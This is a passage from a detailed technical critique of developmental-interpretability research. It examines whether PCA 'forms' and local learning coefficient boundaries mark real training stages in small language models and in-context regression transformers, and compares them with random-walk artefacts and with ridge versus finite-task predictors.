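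The approximation is also weakest near t₀, where it is most needed. It omits the difference between the heuristic and the correct answer on J because the gradient towards the heuristic is much larger. But that gradient shrinks as the outputs approach the heuristic, so the omitted term may no longer be small near t₀. The toy model also measures distance only on J, while the PC scores combine all the inputs. The form would be visible in the plots only if the outputs on other inputs moved little at the time, or moved in directions that the three components don't cover.

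### An exact form would require training to stop

The definition of a form has a consequence that Hoogland and colleagues do not draw, although it follows from equations they publish. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the differences between the trajectory's PC scores and the coordinates of Q. A vertex in the PC1–PC2 plot means that d₁² + d₂² has zero first, second and third derivatives at the form's step. The other two plots give the same condition for d₁² + d₃² and d₂² + d₃². Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third leaves 2d₁², so d₁² must satisfy the condition by itself, and so must d₂² and d₃². For each component k, the first two derivatives give

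d_k · d_k′ = 0

(d_k′)² + d_k · d_k″ = 0

If d_k is not zero, the first equation makes d_k′ zero. If d_k is zero, the second equation reduces to (d_k′)² = 0, so d_k′ is again zero. The trajectory therefore has zero velocity in all three PC scores.

The parabola shows what goes wrong for a moving trajectory. Suppose PC1 and PC2 follow (t, 1 − t²) while PC3 stays constant. The PC1–PC2 plot has a vertex at t = 0, but in the PC1–PC3 plot the same motion is a straight line. There, the squared distance to any centre Q above or below the point at t = 0 is t² plus a constant, so no choice of Q can make it flat.

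A trajectory that never stops therefore has no exact forms. Hoogland and colleagues introduced forms because they saw no stops, so the six they report, two in the language model and four in the regression transformer, can only meet the definition approximately. They checked the first of the two equations, which requires each PC score either to be at a critical point or to equal the form's coordinate. Of the 18 scores involved, they list six with no critical point nearby, and these differ from the form's coordinates by 0 to 10 units. They did not check the second equation, which a score violates if it equals the coordinate but is still moving.

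An approximate form can still be useful. If the trajectory moves only a short way compared with its distance from Q, that distance stays nearly constant even though the equations do not hold. But then whether a form exists depends on how much change counts as "nearly constant", and the paper sets no limit.

The paper's appendix also has a more formal definition, under which nearly every training step would have a form, whereas under the pairwise definition a moving trajectory has none. The formal definition requires only that the squared distance from Q to the trajectory in the full three-dimensional space have zero first, second and third derivatives. These conditions are three linear equations for the three coordinates of Q, and they have exactly one solution at almost every point of a curve that twists through space. For the curve (t, t², t³), the solution is (0, 1/2, 0) at t = 0 and (20,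 −25, 12) at t = 1. The forms in the paper come from a visual search whose strictness is somewhere between that of the two definitions.

### Random walks also turn smoothly

The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* shows how easily PCA can mislead here. It plots random walks, in which every step goes in a random direction, along their top two components. A walk in 5 dimensions looks random, but a walk in 500 dimensions traces a smooth arch that looks like directed movement. The post's author had once seen similar curves from a Langevin sampler, the kind used to estimate the LLC, and had concluded that the sampler must have a hidden bias.

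This happens because random steps in a space of many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. After a suitable rotation, the walker's position after t steps is approximately a list of t ones followed by zeros. That list doesn't depend on which random steps the walker took, so all such walks have nearly the same shape, and PCA always finds the same curve.

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives this curve. For a walk of n steps, the score on component k at step t is proportional to cos(πkt/n)/k, and the component explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched both formulas closely. The result holds for any step distribution with zero mean and finite covariance, as long as the steps vary in many more independent directions than there are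 steps.

| Share of variance | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Language model | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Regression transformer | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

The language model's principal components explain shares of the variance close to those expected for a random walk, so the 78% explained by the first three is no evidence of simple, organised development. The similarity doesn't mean that training is a random walk, since the loss falls steadily and the model learns recognisable things. The regression transformer matches a random walk less well, even if we allow for constant drift. Drift would take over the first component, and the later components would divide the remaining variance as in a random walk without drift. With 65% of the variance in PC1, PC2 should then explain about 21%, but it explains only 8%.

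Real training can closely resemble a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied PCA to the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, at different points of a 150,000-step run. The components' shares of variance generally followed the random-walk formula, except that the first component's share was too large, as it would be for a random walk with drift. The projected curves from the middle of training looked much like those of a random walk. Outputs might behave differently from weights because many outputs change together.

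Smooth turns can also arise when many outputs go through the same change at slightly different times. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes this problem in recordings of brain cells. If each cell follows the same signal z(t) with its own small time shift τ, its response is approximately z + τz′, so PCA returns the signal as one component and its rate of change as another. In training, the shared signal might be an S-shaped learning curve. For the standard logistic curve, z′ = z(1 − z), so plotting one component against the other gives a parabola with its vertex at z = 1/2. That turn would reflect a real change but mark its middle rather than the boundary where it ends.

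In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) draw a general lesson from Shinn's related work on false oscillations in PCA. Methods like PCA optimise particular statistical properties of the data, and the result need not match the explanation that looks most natural. Hoogland and colleagues treat the random-walk curves as the null hypothesis and accept that a turning point alone is not enough evidence of a developmental event. They also warn against dismissing every plot that resembles these curves, because their models' PC scores look sinusoidal during only some parts of training. The latest version of their paper cites the work on random walks as a caution about studying loss landscapes with dimensionality reduction.

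### How well the safeguards work

Their main safeguard is that a form must appear in all three plots at once. We can test this safeguard with the formula for the random walk. In units where the PC1 score is x = cos(πt/n), the PC2 score is x² − 1/2, by the double-angle formula. This is the parabola from the vertex example, turned upside down and shifted. Every high-dimensional random walk therefore has a vertex halfway through its PC1–PC2 plot, and the circle there is centred on the walk's average position.

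The PC2–PC3 plot also has a vertex at this step, with the same centre. In the PC1–PC3 plot, the curve instead runs straight through the centre, and its vertices come about 32% and 68% of the way through the walk, where the PC1–PC2 plot has none. Requiring a vertex in all three plots at the same step therefore excludes an ideal random walk, but only because of the PC1–PC3 plot.

The numerical check on the PC scores does not rule out a random walk. Halfway through such a walk, the PC1 and PC3 scores both equal the centre's coordinate, which is zero, and the PC2 score is at a minimum, so the walk satisfies the check exactly. The reported forms satisfy it only to within 10 units.

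The number and timing of the forms are stronger evidence against a random walk. An ideal random walk has a single vertex in its PC1–PC2 plot, at the halfway point, whereas Hoogland and colleagues report several forms in each model, all in the first half of training. The early timing is weaker evidence than the number, since networks often change faster early on and a random walk with shrinking steps would also turn early. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that such a walk closely resembles the full training run of a linear regression model. Several forms in one run are harder to explain by shrinking steps.

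Another safeguard is to plot the squared distance from each form without smoothing. Hoogland and colleagues found flat bottoms in these plots, although they still took the centres from the smoothed curves. For a random walk, the expected squared distance from its average position after a fraction s of the walk is proportional to (s − 1/2)² + 1/12. The bottom of this curve is quadratic, so the walk fails the strict test for a form. But over the middle fifth of the walk, the curve rises above its minimum by at most 4% of its full range. A quartic bottom of the same width would rise by at most 0.16%. Both could look flat in a figure, and telling them apart would require fitting a curve to the distances, which the paper doesn't report.

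Smoothing can also create vertices. Suppose the output trajectory moves in a straight line at constant speed, makes a sudden right-angled turn and continues at the same speed. A Gaussian kernel rounds off the corner and leaves a vertex exactly where the turn was. The radius of the fitted circle is about 0.89 times the distance the trajectory covers in one standard deviation of the kernel. The vertex therefore marks the step of a real turn, but the smoothing determines the circle's size and the position of its centre. Hoogland and colleagues argue that smoothing is unlikely to produce matching features in all three plots. This argument is weak for a sudden turn, because a single turn in three dimensions usually shows up in every plot at about the same step. A form created this way could still mark a stage boundary correctly, but its point Q would not be a heuristic the network had learned.

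Too few checkpoints make smooth turns look sharp. Olsson and colleagues used few checkpoints and saw a sharp point in their plots where Hoogland and colleagues, who used more, found a smooth vertex.

A direct test would count the forms that the same procedure finds in data without stages. A reader commenting on *The purposeful drunkard* suggests shuffling the data, repeating the PCA and comparing the eigenvalues. This test would be too easy to pass, because shuffling removes each checkpoint's dependence on earlier ones, so even a pure random walk would differ clearly from its shuffled version. A better comparison would keep the changes between successive checkpoints in order, reverse the sign of each one at random and add them up again. The artificial run would have the same step sizes at the same times as the real one, but no consistent direction. Someone could search for forms in the real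 run and a few hundred artificial ones without knowing which was real. Hoogland and colleagues report no test of this kind, so the rate at which their procedure finds forms by chance is unknown.

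## The comparison in the language model

Only two of the language model's four stage boundaries have a form nearby. The table lists the forms alongside the LLC boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues found in the same training run.

| Stage | Steps | LLC change | Loss change | Form near the end of the stage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | +26.4 | −2.33 | none | |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | +22.5 | −1.22 | step 7,000 | 500 steps |
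| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −1.57 | −0.18 | none | |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | +8.62 | −0.40 | step 17,700 | 700 steps |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | +1.77 | −0.34 | end of training | |

Both forms come slightly after their boundaries, by 7.7% and 4.1% of the boundary's step number. Whether a boundary has a form does not obviously depend on the kind of boundary. The two with a form are a peak and a pause in the LLC curve, and the two without are a pause and a trough.

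The team did not analyse LM5 for forms, and LM5 takes up 66% of the run, so the lack of later forms is not evidence that the output trajectory stopped turning. The form at step 17,700 does fall within the first 700 steps of LM5. The forms also come from a single run, whereas LM1 to LM4 appeared in the LLC in all five seeds.

The boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are barely visible in the loss. From step 900 to step 17,000, the loss fell at almost the same average rate in each stage, by 0.43 per doubling of training steps in LM2, 0.47 in LM3 and 0.40 in LM4. Only in LM5 did the rate drop to about half, at 0.22 per doubling.

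### How precise the match is

Smoothing the output trajectory limits how precisely anyone can place a form. If the kernel's width is measured in checkpoints, which are saved 10 steps apart, and grows steadily, its standard deviation is about 760 steps at the first form and about 1,150 at the second. Both gaps are smaller than that, so the data are consistent with gaps of zero.

The influence ranges are harder to reconcile with the boundaries. The first form's range runs from step 6,500 to step 10,000. It starts at the end of LM2 but covers all of LM3 and the first 1,500 steps of LM4. The trajectory therefore stays at a nearly constant distance from the first form as it passes the boundary at step 8,500, and the outputs make one long turn through a period in which the LLC curve shows LM3 as a separate stage.

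The second form runs from 17,500 to 25,000, entirely after the boundary at 17,000. This order makes sense if the form marks the end of learning about induction, because the outputs would settle into an orbit once that learning was complete. But the orbit then falls within LM5, a stage in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in behaviour or structure.

Both vertices are also very close to the start of their ranges. The second comes 200 steps after its range begins and 7,300 steps before it ends. At an exact vertex, the distance to the centre barely changes on either side, so the range should extend about equally far along the curve in each direction. Slower movement later in training would make the second half of the range last longer, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole 36 to 1 ratio. Neighbouring points on such a long arc have almost the same fitted circle,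 so the exact position of the vertex may depend on small details of the smoothing.

The match depends on which point in each range is compared with the boundaries. The midpoints of the two ranges are steps 8,250 and 21,250. The first midpoint is 250 steps from the boundary at 8,500 and 1,750 from the one at 6,500, while the second is 4,250 steps from the nearest boundary. The vertex is the natural choice because it is part of the definition of a form, but the ranges show that it gives only a rough time for a change.

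### The checks on the PC scores

In the language model, three of the six PC scores have no critical point near the form, so they should equal the form's coordinates. Hoogland and colleagues compare the two:

| Form | Component | Score of the network | Coordinate of the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (step 7,000) | PC1 | 109 | 99 |
| 2 (step 17,700) | PC1 | −31 | −21 |
| 2 (step 17,700) | PC2 | 33 | 33 |

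The PC1 score fell by 140 units between the two forms, or about 13 units per 1,000 steps. At that average rate, each difference of 10 corresponds to about 760 training steps, slightly more than the gaps between the forms and their boundaries. The network reached the first form's PC1 coordinate after step 7,000 and passed the second form's before step 17,700. The checks are therefore compatible with the forms, but they cannot determine the timing to within a few hundred steps.

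The exact agreement in the last row is weaker than it looks because PC2 was still changing at that step. At an exact form, PC2 would not be changing.

### What the network learned in each stage

In LM1, the network learned bigrams. Its bigram score reached its lowest value at about step 900, only 0.3 nats above the minimum that any predictor could achieve. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy when the logarithms are natural ones, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

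During LM2, the model learned longer fixed sequences, called n-grams, where n is the number of tokens. To find common ones, the team took the vocabulary of GPT-2, which contains many whole words, and split each entry with the smaller tokenizer. For example, "Linux" becomes the three tokens "L", "in" and "ux". For each length n, they kept the first 1,000 sequences, which tend to be the most frequent. They divided the model's loss at position n of ordinary text by its loss on the last token of these sequences, which corrects for the model's general improvement in using context. For sequences of three and four tokens, this ratio rose during LM2 to several times its baseline of 1.

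Learning n-grams requires information about the order of the tokens. The network gets this from the positional embedding, a learned vector for each of the 1,024 positions. Setting these vectors to zero made a negligible difference to the loss, measured at 13 positions, until the end of LM1. From then on, it made the predictions worse. By step 6,400, the first principal component of the positional embedding explained 94.2% of the variance, compared with about 61% for a random walk. The vectors then lay roughly along a line, possibly a curved one, which would make it easier for an attention head to attend to several recent tokens.

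The induction circuit started to form in LM3, when attention to the preceding token began to rise in heads 2 and 5 of the first layer, which became the previous-token heads. Hoogland and colleagues describe this rise as continuing through LM4. In LM4, the prefix-matching score began to rise for heads 7 and 8 of the second layer, which became the induction heads, and the in-context learning score improved. In the text samples, for example, the network predicted the name "D/urs/ley" better after its first appearance.

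Part of the circuit began forming before LM3. The team also measured composition, the degree to which a head in the second layer reads from the directions that a head in the first layer writes to. The future induction heads began composing with first-layer heads near the start of LM2, more than 5,000 steps before the previous-token heads showed their characteristic attention. Later, they kept composing with the two previous-token heads while their composition scores with other first-layer heads dropped. The boundary at step 6,500 therefore marks the point where the circuit, already partly formed, begins to show in the attention patterns.

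Of the four boundaries, the one at step 900 has the clearest support from these measurements. Bigram learning, positional information and n-grams all change there, but no form appears. Smoothing over a fixed number of steps would hide more at step 900 than later, so the absence of a form is weak evidence about whether the outputs changed direction.

### What the forms contain

Hoogland and colleagues interpreted each form by computing the mean and standard deviation of the 10,000 logits at its centre and looking at the extreme entries.

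The first form distinguishes starting a word from continuing one. Many of the high logits occur where the next token begins with a space and so starts a new word, as in "of" followed by "the". Many of the low ones occur in the middle of a word, as in "port/ra/it". The team summarise the form as "it's a good heuristic to keep words short". They acknowledge that this division is coarse and could hide finer structure.

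The second form concerns induction patterns, places where a token appears again and is followed by the same token as before. One example is "Euro/p/a" in a passage about a space mission, where the word had last appeared 56 tokens earlier. The team compared the share of induction patterns among logits more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean with their share in the whole sample. They found that the form gives induction patterns extreme logits, both high and low. The low ones are odd cases, and the first five are repetitions of the replacement character, which stands for text that a computer could not decode.

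We would expect high logits on induction patterns if the form represented the rule "repeat what came next last time". Low logits on some of these patterns do not fit that rule, and may reflect an exception for meaningless repetitions or something unrelated. A high logit for one token also means little if competing tokens have equally high logits.

### Whether content matches stage

The second form is the better match. It reflects induction, and induction heads formed during LM4. Its vertex comes just after LM4 ends, as the toy model of a heuristic predicts.

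The first form fits less well because it concerns word boundaries, while the stage ending at step 6,500 is best known for n-grams such as "L/in/ux", most of which continue words. A heuristic that keeps words short would lower the scores of these continuations. Hoogland and colleagues reply that the form accounts for only part of the gradient, and that the rest can raise the scores of correct continuations. This is possible, but it makes the interpretation hard to refute, because any learning that goes against the form can be attributed to the rest of the gradient.

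A simple calculation suggests another reading. The form is a weighted sum of the three principal components, with weights 99, −5 and 14, so 98% of its squared length lies along PC1. Its content is therefore almost entirely that of PC1, and the team noticed the resemblance. But PC1, with 56% of the variance, is the main direction of change over the whole run, and two thirds of the checkpoints used to compute it come from LM5, so nothing about it is specific to step 7,000.

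If the scores are measured from the average checkpoint, as is usual in PCA, the first form may show little more than how an early network differs from a later one. A network at step 7,000 has not yet learned many of the cues that help it finish long words, so compared with the average it would score continuations low and new words relatively high. The fall of the PC1 score from 109 to −31 is consistent with this, as it moves the outputs away from new words and towards continuations. On this reading, the early network scored new words relatively high because it was slower to learn how to finish words, not because it had learned to keep them short.

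This problem is less severe for the second form. Its weights are −21, 33 and 30, which put 18%, 45% and 37% of its squared length along the three components. The team also report that their induction measurements distinguish it from PC2, so it does not simply repeat what PC2 shows.

A direct test of the first form would compute the loss at every checkpoint separately for tokens that start words and tokens that continue them. If a heuristic about word length came to an end near step 7,000, the gap between the two losses should change trend there. The n-gram score is not enough to test this, because it covers only common sequences and does not compare them with new words.

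### The turn in larger models

Olsson and colleagues had already seen a turn in a plot of principal components when induction heads form. According to Hoogland and colleagues, the turn appeared in transformers of up to 13 billion parameters, almost 4,000 times the size of their own language model. This is the best evidence that such turns are not peculiar to one small network.

How the two findings correspond is less clear. Hoogland and colleagues match the earlier turn to the PC1–PC2 vertex of their first form, whose content is new words, rather than to their second form, whose content is induction. In their network, the first form comes at step 7,000, after the previous-token heads begin to form but before the prefix-matching score rises. Its influence range extends into LM4, so the turn overlaps with the start of induction-head formation. The turn could therefore be taken as a sign of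 induction based on its timing, or of word boundaries based on its content.

Olsson and colleagues plotted losses rather than logits, and the two need not turn at the same step. The results for the larger models support the claim that output trajectories turn at around this point in training, but they include no LLC curves, so they do not show that an LLC boundary would be there too.

### The one-layer model

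Hoogland and colleagues also trained a language model with a single attention layer and 3,091,336 parameters. Its early development was very similar to that of the two-layer model. At step 900 in both models, the bigram score reached its minimum, the positional embedding became useful and the n-gram scores began to improve suddenly.

The LLC has a boundary at this step in both models, but the curves leading up to it differ. In the two-layer model, the estimate rises throughout LM1 and then pauses. In the one-layer model, it falls between steps 400 and 900, so step 900 is the second boundary rather than the first. The team did not closely investigate this fall, but they note that it comes before a visible bump in the loss, as the fall in LM3 does in the two-layer model.

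The agreement at step 900 is encouraging for the LLC, because the same change in behaviour lies at a boundary in two different networks. The extra boundary is a reason for caution, because none of the reported measurements explains what happened at step 400. The sampler settings also differed between the models, with a step size of 0.003 and a localisation strength of 300 for the smaller model, and 0.001 and 100 for the larger one. The fall could therefore be a real simplification or a product of the estimation.

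The team report no forms for the one-layer model, although it would be a useful control for the second form because a single layer cannot build the two-head induction circuit. If that circuit produces the form at step 17,700, the same analysis of the one-layer model should find no turn with induction patterns at its centre. A similar turn would suggest another cause, such as a general slowing of training or the geometry of PCA.

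## Both signals when the number of regression tasks varies

The 2024 regression transformer got a new task in every context, so memorising tasks would not have helped it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, drew tasks from a fixed list and trained networks on lists of different lengths. On lists of moderate length, the networks first came close to a method that works for any task, then moved to one that works best for the tasks on the list. Both methods have exact formulas, which makes this shift easier to interpret than the forms in the 2024 models.

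Task diversity, M, is the number of tasks on the list. The team trained 24 networks. Of these, 23 had lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks, and one had a new task in every context (M = ∞). Longer lists contain the shorter ones, so all the lists share their first task. Each task is a vector of eight numbers, twice as many as in 2024, and each context has 16 pairs. The noise variance is again 0.125.

The main networks have two layers, four attention heads per layer and 2.65 million parameters, about 51 times as many as the 2024 model. They trained for 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. The learning rate rose to 0.003 over the first 50,000 steps and then stayed constant. All 24 networks started from the same initial weights, and each task diversity had only one run. Three smaller architectures gave similar results, but without repeated seeds we can't tell how much the timing of a turn varies by chance.

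### Ridge regression and the finite-task predictor

Both reference methods estimate the task vector from the examples so far, then take the dot product of that estimate with the new x. Both are Bayesian and differ only in their prior, the distribution of tasks they assume before seeing any examples.

Ridge regression assumes that tasks come from a standard normal distribution. Its estimate is

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

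where the rows of X are the earlier inputs, Y lists their outputs and σ² is the noise variance. This is ordinary least squares with a pull towards zero, which matters most when there are few examples.

The finite-task predictor assumes that each of the M tasks on the list is equally likely. (Its usual name is dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error.) Its estimate is a weighted average of those tasks, in which task t has a weight proportional to

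exp(−Σ(y − t·x)² / 2σ²)

with the sum running over the earlier examples. Tasks that fit the examples badly get almost no weight.

Suppose that tasks are single numbers, the list contains only 1 and −1, and the context so far has one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5. Ridge estimates the task as 0.5/1.125, which is about 0.44. The finite-task predictor weights the task 1 by exp(−1) and the task −1 by exp(−9), so its estimate is above 0.999. That estimate is almost exactly right if the task came from the list, but ridge is much closer if the example came from a new task of 0.5.

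For any finite list of tasks, the finite-task predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution. Its advantage over ridge shrinks as the list grows, because a longer list better approximates the normal distribution its tasks came from. The advantage also shrinks as examples accumulate within a context, since enough examples identify the task under either prior.

### Why a network might approach ridge first

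Ridge always has a higher expected training loss, so it needs some other advantage to attract a network. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this advantage is simplicity, and use the free energy formula to describe the tradeoff. They imagine one region of weight space that approximately implements ridge and another that approximately implements the finite-task predictor, and distinguish three cases:

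- With few tasks, memorising them is both simpler and more accurate than ridge, so training should go straight to the finite-task predictor.
- At intermediate diversity, memorising is more accurate but more complex. Ridge has the lower free energy until n/log n exceeds the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss.
- With many tasks, memorising improves the loss only slightly and costs much more complexity, so the balance may not tip before training ends.

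In the second case, turns should come later at higher diversity. In the earlier example of two minima, halving the loss difference would delay the tipping point from about 9,100 to about 19,800 samples.

This is the same analogy with Bayesian inference as in 2024. The formula also assumes that the network is at a local minimum of its training loss, and a network that moves steadily away from ridge regression has probably not reached one.

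### Joint trajectory analysis

The 2024 analysis computed principal components separately for each run, whereas Carroll and colleagues computed one set for all 24 runs, adapting a method from neuroscience. They gave every checkpoint the same 512 sequences, all from the first task on the list, and recorded its 16 predictions for each sequence. This gave 8,192 outputs per checkpoint, none from the untrained output rows that complicated the earlier analysis. With 2,203 checkpoints per run, the combined matrix has 52,872 rows.

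They then placed ridge and the finite-task predictor for each M in the same space. The first component followed the loss on the shared task, and the second followed the difference between ridge and the finite-task predictors, although these reference predictors were not used to compute the components. The second component gives the most weight to the third to fifth predictions in each context, which are based on only two to four examples and are among those on which the two methods differ most.

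In the plane of the first two components, networks trained on few tasks go almost straight to their finite-task predictor. As the number of tasks M increases, the path bends further towards the ridge regression predictor before turning back. Above a threshold value of M, the networks go to ridge and stay there.

In a single run, researchers must infer what a turn means from the outputs near it, as with the language model's form about short words. Here, the reference points show where the network is heading before and after the turn. The other runs also serve as controls, because there is no reason to expect a general artefact of PCA to bend trajectories towards ridge at intermediate diversity but not at low diversity.

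The first two components explain only 27.5% of the variance. This is still more than chance would produce, since 24 independent random walks of equal size from a common starting point would put at most about 9% into two components. But networks with the same initial weights and similar data should share some directions of change anyway, so exceeding chance is weak evidence about the turn. Because the two components leave out most of the variance, a network can look close to ridge in their plane and be far from it in the other dimensions. The team therefore also measured distances in the full output space, which confirmed that networks at intermediate diversity approximate ridge around the turn.

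The curves depend on which checkpoints are used. The main analysis combines evenly and logarithmically spaced checkpoints, and the logarithmic ones alone give similar curves. The evenly spaced ones alone give fairly different curves, which suggests that other changes dominate when late training has more weight. The 2024 analysis used evenly spaced checkpoints, so it could have missed a turn like this early in training.

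Since PCA can produce turning points by itself, Carroll and colleagues trust this one only because it agrees with the loss on new tasks.

### When the networks turn

The reported turning times come from that loss, not from the principal components. Each turning time is the step of the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 512 sequences whose tasks came from the normal distribution instead of the list.

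| Tasks on the list | Step of lowest loss on new tasks | Outputs at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,860 | finite-task predictor |
| 16 | 2,570 | finite-task predictor |
| 24 | 3,030 | finite-task predictor |
| 32 | 3,180 | finite-task predictor |
| 46 | 3,300 | finite-task predictor |
| 64 | 9,200 | finite-task predictor |
| 90 | 12,540 | finite-task predictor |
| 128 | 14,700 | finite-task predictor |
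| 182 | 24,900 | in between |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 362 | 28,300 | ridge |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge |

The loss on new tasks clearly falls and rises again for lists of 16 to 128 tasks. With 8 tasks, it falls only part of the way towards ridge, and with 182 or 256 it rises only part of the way back. With 362 or more, the networks never leave ridge, so the step in the table is just the lowest point of the curve and not really a turning point.

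As predicted, the turns come later with more tasks, but the delay grows unevenly. Going from 32 to 46 tasks delays the turn by 120 steps, while going from 46 to 64 delays it by 5,900. The small differences are hard to interpret because the team smoothed the loss curves with a Gaussian kernel of standard deviation 20. If the unit is checkpoints, the standard deviation is about 500 steps at this point in training.

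All the turns happen while the learning rate is still rising, so later steps change the weights more than earlier ones. Between 16 and 128 tasks, the turning time grows by a factor of 5.7, but the sum of the learning rates up to the turn grows by a factor of about 33. A constant learning rate could therefore give a quite different relation between the number of tasks and the turning time.

Carroll and colleagues report that the turning points of the PC2 scores coincide with the lowest points of the loss on new tasks. They base this on plots of the two sets of curves and do not list separate steps for PC2.

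### The LLC at the end of training

The explanation of the turn requires the finite-task solution to become more complex than ridge as M grows. The LLC is defined only for a particular setting of a network's weights, so this can't be tested directly on the two ideal predictors. The team instead used the final checkpoints of low-diversity networks as stand-ins for the finite-task predictor, and the final checkpoint of the M = ∞ network as a stand-in for ridge.

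The estimates mostly follow the expected pattern. For networks that end at the finite-task predictor, the estimated LLC rises with M and passes the ridge value at about the task diversity where the detour through ridge begins. High-diversity networks have nearly the same LLC as the M = ∞ network. The loss advantage of memorising also shrinks as M grows. The rise in LLC is the most informative of these results, because the LLC could have fallen instead, which would have contradicted the explanation.

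But above 32 tasks, the estimated LLC of the finite-task networks levels off. Carroll and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that these networks only partly approximate the finite-task predictor. The plateau covers the range from 46 to 128 tasks, where the turn is delayed most, so rising complexity as measured by the LLC doesn't explain that delay. A shrinking loss advantage could still explain it.

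Above the threshold, no network ends at the finite-task predictor, so there are no weights from which to estimate its LLC. The claim that memorising is much more complex than ridge at high diversity is therefore untested.

Some of the estimates the team did obtain are also doubtful. They ran eight chains per checkpoint, discarding the first 2,500 steps of each and recording the next 1,500. In a check of 25 checkpoints, the mean loss drifted by less than 1% over the recorded steps for 16 and by less than 2% for 22. The clearest exceptions were the final checkpoints of low-diversity runs, which are among the stand-ins for the finite-task predictor. A stricter convergence test suggested that most chains were far from converged, but the team set it aside as too sensitive to tiny trends.

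### The LLC during training

An appendix plots the estimated LLC throughout each run and marks the turning time. Except at very low task diversity, the curves plateau early and fall later. At some of the lower intermediate diversities, the LLC rises sharply around the turning time. This is consistent with a move from a simpler solution resembling ridge regression to a more complex one resembling the finite-task predictor.

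At higher intermediate diversities, the rise in LLC is weaker or absent, although the LLC stays above that of the M = ∞ network. The outputs still turn in these runs, but the LLC shows no clear sign of the change. The turns come close to or during the general fall in LLC, and Carroll and colleagues think this fall may hide the rise. They link the fall to the collapse of internal weights that Hoogland and colleagues observed in 2024, and propose preventing the collapse to see whether the rise appears.

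Carroll and colleagues compared the direction of change and rough timing judged from plots, but not boundary times. They did not locate LLC boundaries or forms, or measure the gaps in training steps between turns in the principal components and features of the LLC curve. Even a sharp rise in the LLC at the right time would not be a matching boundary. The 2024 rule would place boundaries where the rise starts and ends, and "around" the turning time could mean either point or neither.

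The sampler settings are another reason for caution. The localisation strength was only 0.01, compared with 100 for the 2024 language model. Over 4,000 steps, localisation this weak cancels about 0.1% of any drift away from the checkpoint, so the drift is limited mostly by the length of the chain. The error from a constant gradient g is about −73g², compared with −4.7g² for the language model. Carroll and colleagues report stable estimates after calibration, but stable estimates can still contain this error.

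### Do two predictors describe the networks?

Later studies of finite task lists support the two-predictor picture for much of training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, modelled a network's outputs as a weighted average of a generalising predictor, which is ridge in the regression task, and a memorising one. The log odds in favour of memorising are

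c · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is the loss advantage of memorising, ΔK is its complexity penalty, and c and α are fitted constants. A third constant sets how strongly complexity counts. With these three constants, the model predicted the outputs of regression transformers with a mean R² of 0.97.

The complexity penalty comes from compressing each predictor's code and data with standard software, so it can be calculated for ideal predictors, which have no LLC. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the analysis by Carroll and colleagues as only qualitative because it lacked such a measure. A tradeoff between loss and complexity can therefore explain the outputs without the LLC, so the outputs alone are not evidence that the LLC is the right measure of complexity.

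An average of two predictors lies on the straight line between them, both in output space and in every plane of principal components. A network that reaches ridge and then gradually memorises would therefore turn a corner at ridge and continue in a straight line. This path would not produce a form, which requires orbiting a point at a constant distance, but smoothing could round the corner into a vertex.

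Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, found the same turn in regression with 32 tasks using a different test. They had the network continue a context with its own predictions, fitted a task to the completed sequence by least squares, and repeated this many times. The distribution of fitted tasks shows which tasks are likely under the network's predictions. During training, this distribution moved first towards the one implied by ridge and later towards the one implied by the finite list.

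This is more informative than comparing single predictions. Aswadi and colleagues show that two quite different distributions over tasks can have the same mean and so give the same average prediction for every x. The joint trajectory analysis uses only single predictions, so it can't distinguish networks that differ in this way.

The evidence is less certain for tasks outside the training list. When Aswadi and colleagues gave a network trained on eight tasks a context from a new task, the distribution they recovered matched neither reference. They could not tell whether the network differed from both or their method had failed. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) found that, on tasks between the training tasks, transformers did about as well as the finite-task predictor when there were few training tasks and better when there were many, as expected from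 a shift towards a general method. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) disputes that transformers implement least squares at all. It is therefore safest to treat ridge as a description of a network's outputs on the inputs tested. Carroll and colleagues likewise leave open whether their networks match either predictor on all inputs.

Researchers also disagree about whether networks eventually memorise at high diversity. For any finite list of tasks, memorising eventually has the lower free energy, yet Carroll and colleagues saw networks stay at ridge. The possible reasons they consider are limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the ability to change. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even at high diversity, and in a simpler task about drawing balls from urns, the time to the crossover to memorising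 grew faster than the number of tasks. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, report evidence of a real threshold in diversity for sequences from Markov chains, where each symbol depends on the one before. The general solution lasted longer and longer as diversity approached the threshold, and they hypothesise that it lasts indefinitely above the threshold.

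That task needed four reference predictors instead of two, because a network can generalise or memorise using either single symbols or pairs. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower boundary between memorising and generalising to a race between circuits that form at different speeds. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a related explanation for another task, where a temporary strategy appears because it forms quickly and shares parts with the strategy that replaces it. Either mechanism could produce a turn in the outputs without a tradeoff in LLC.

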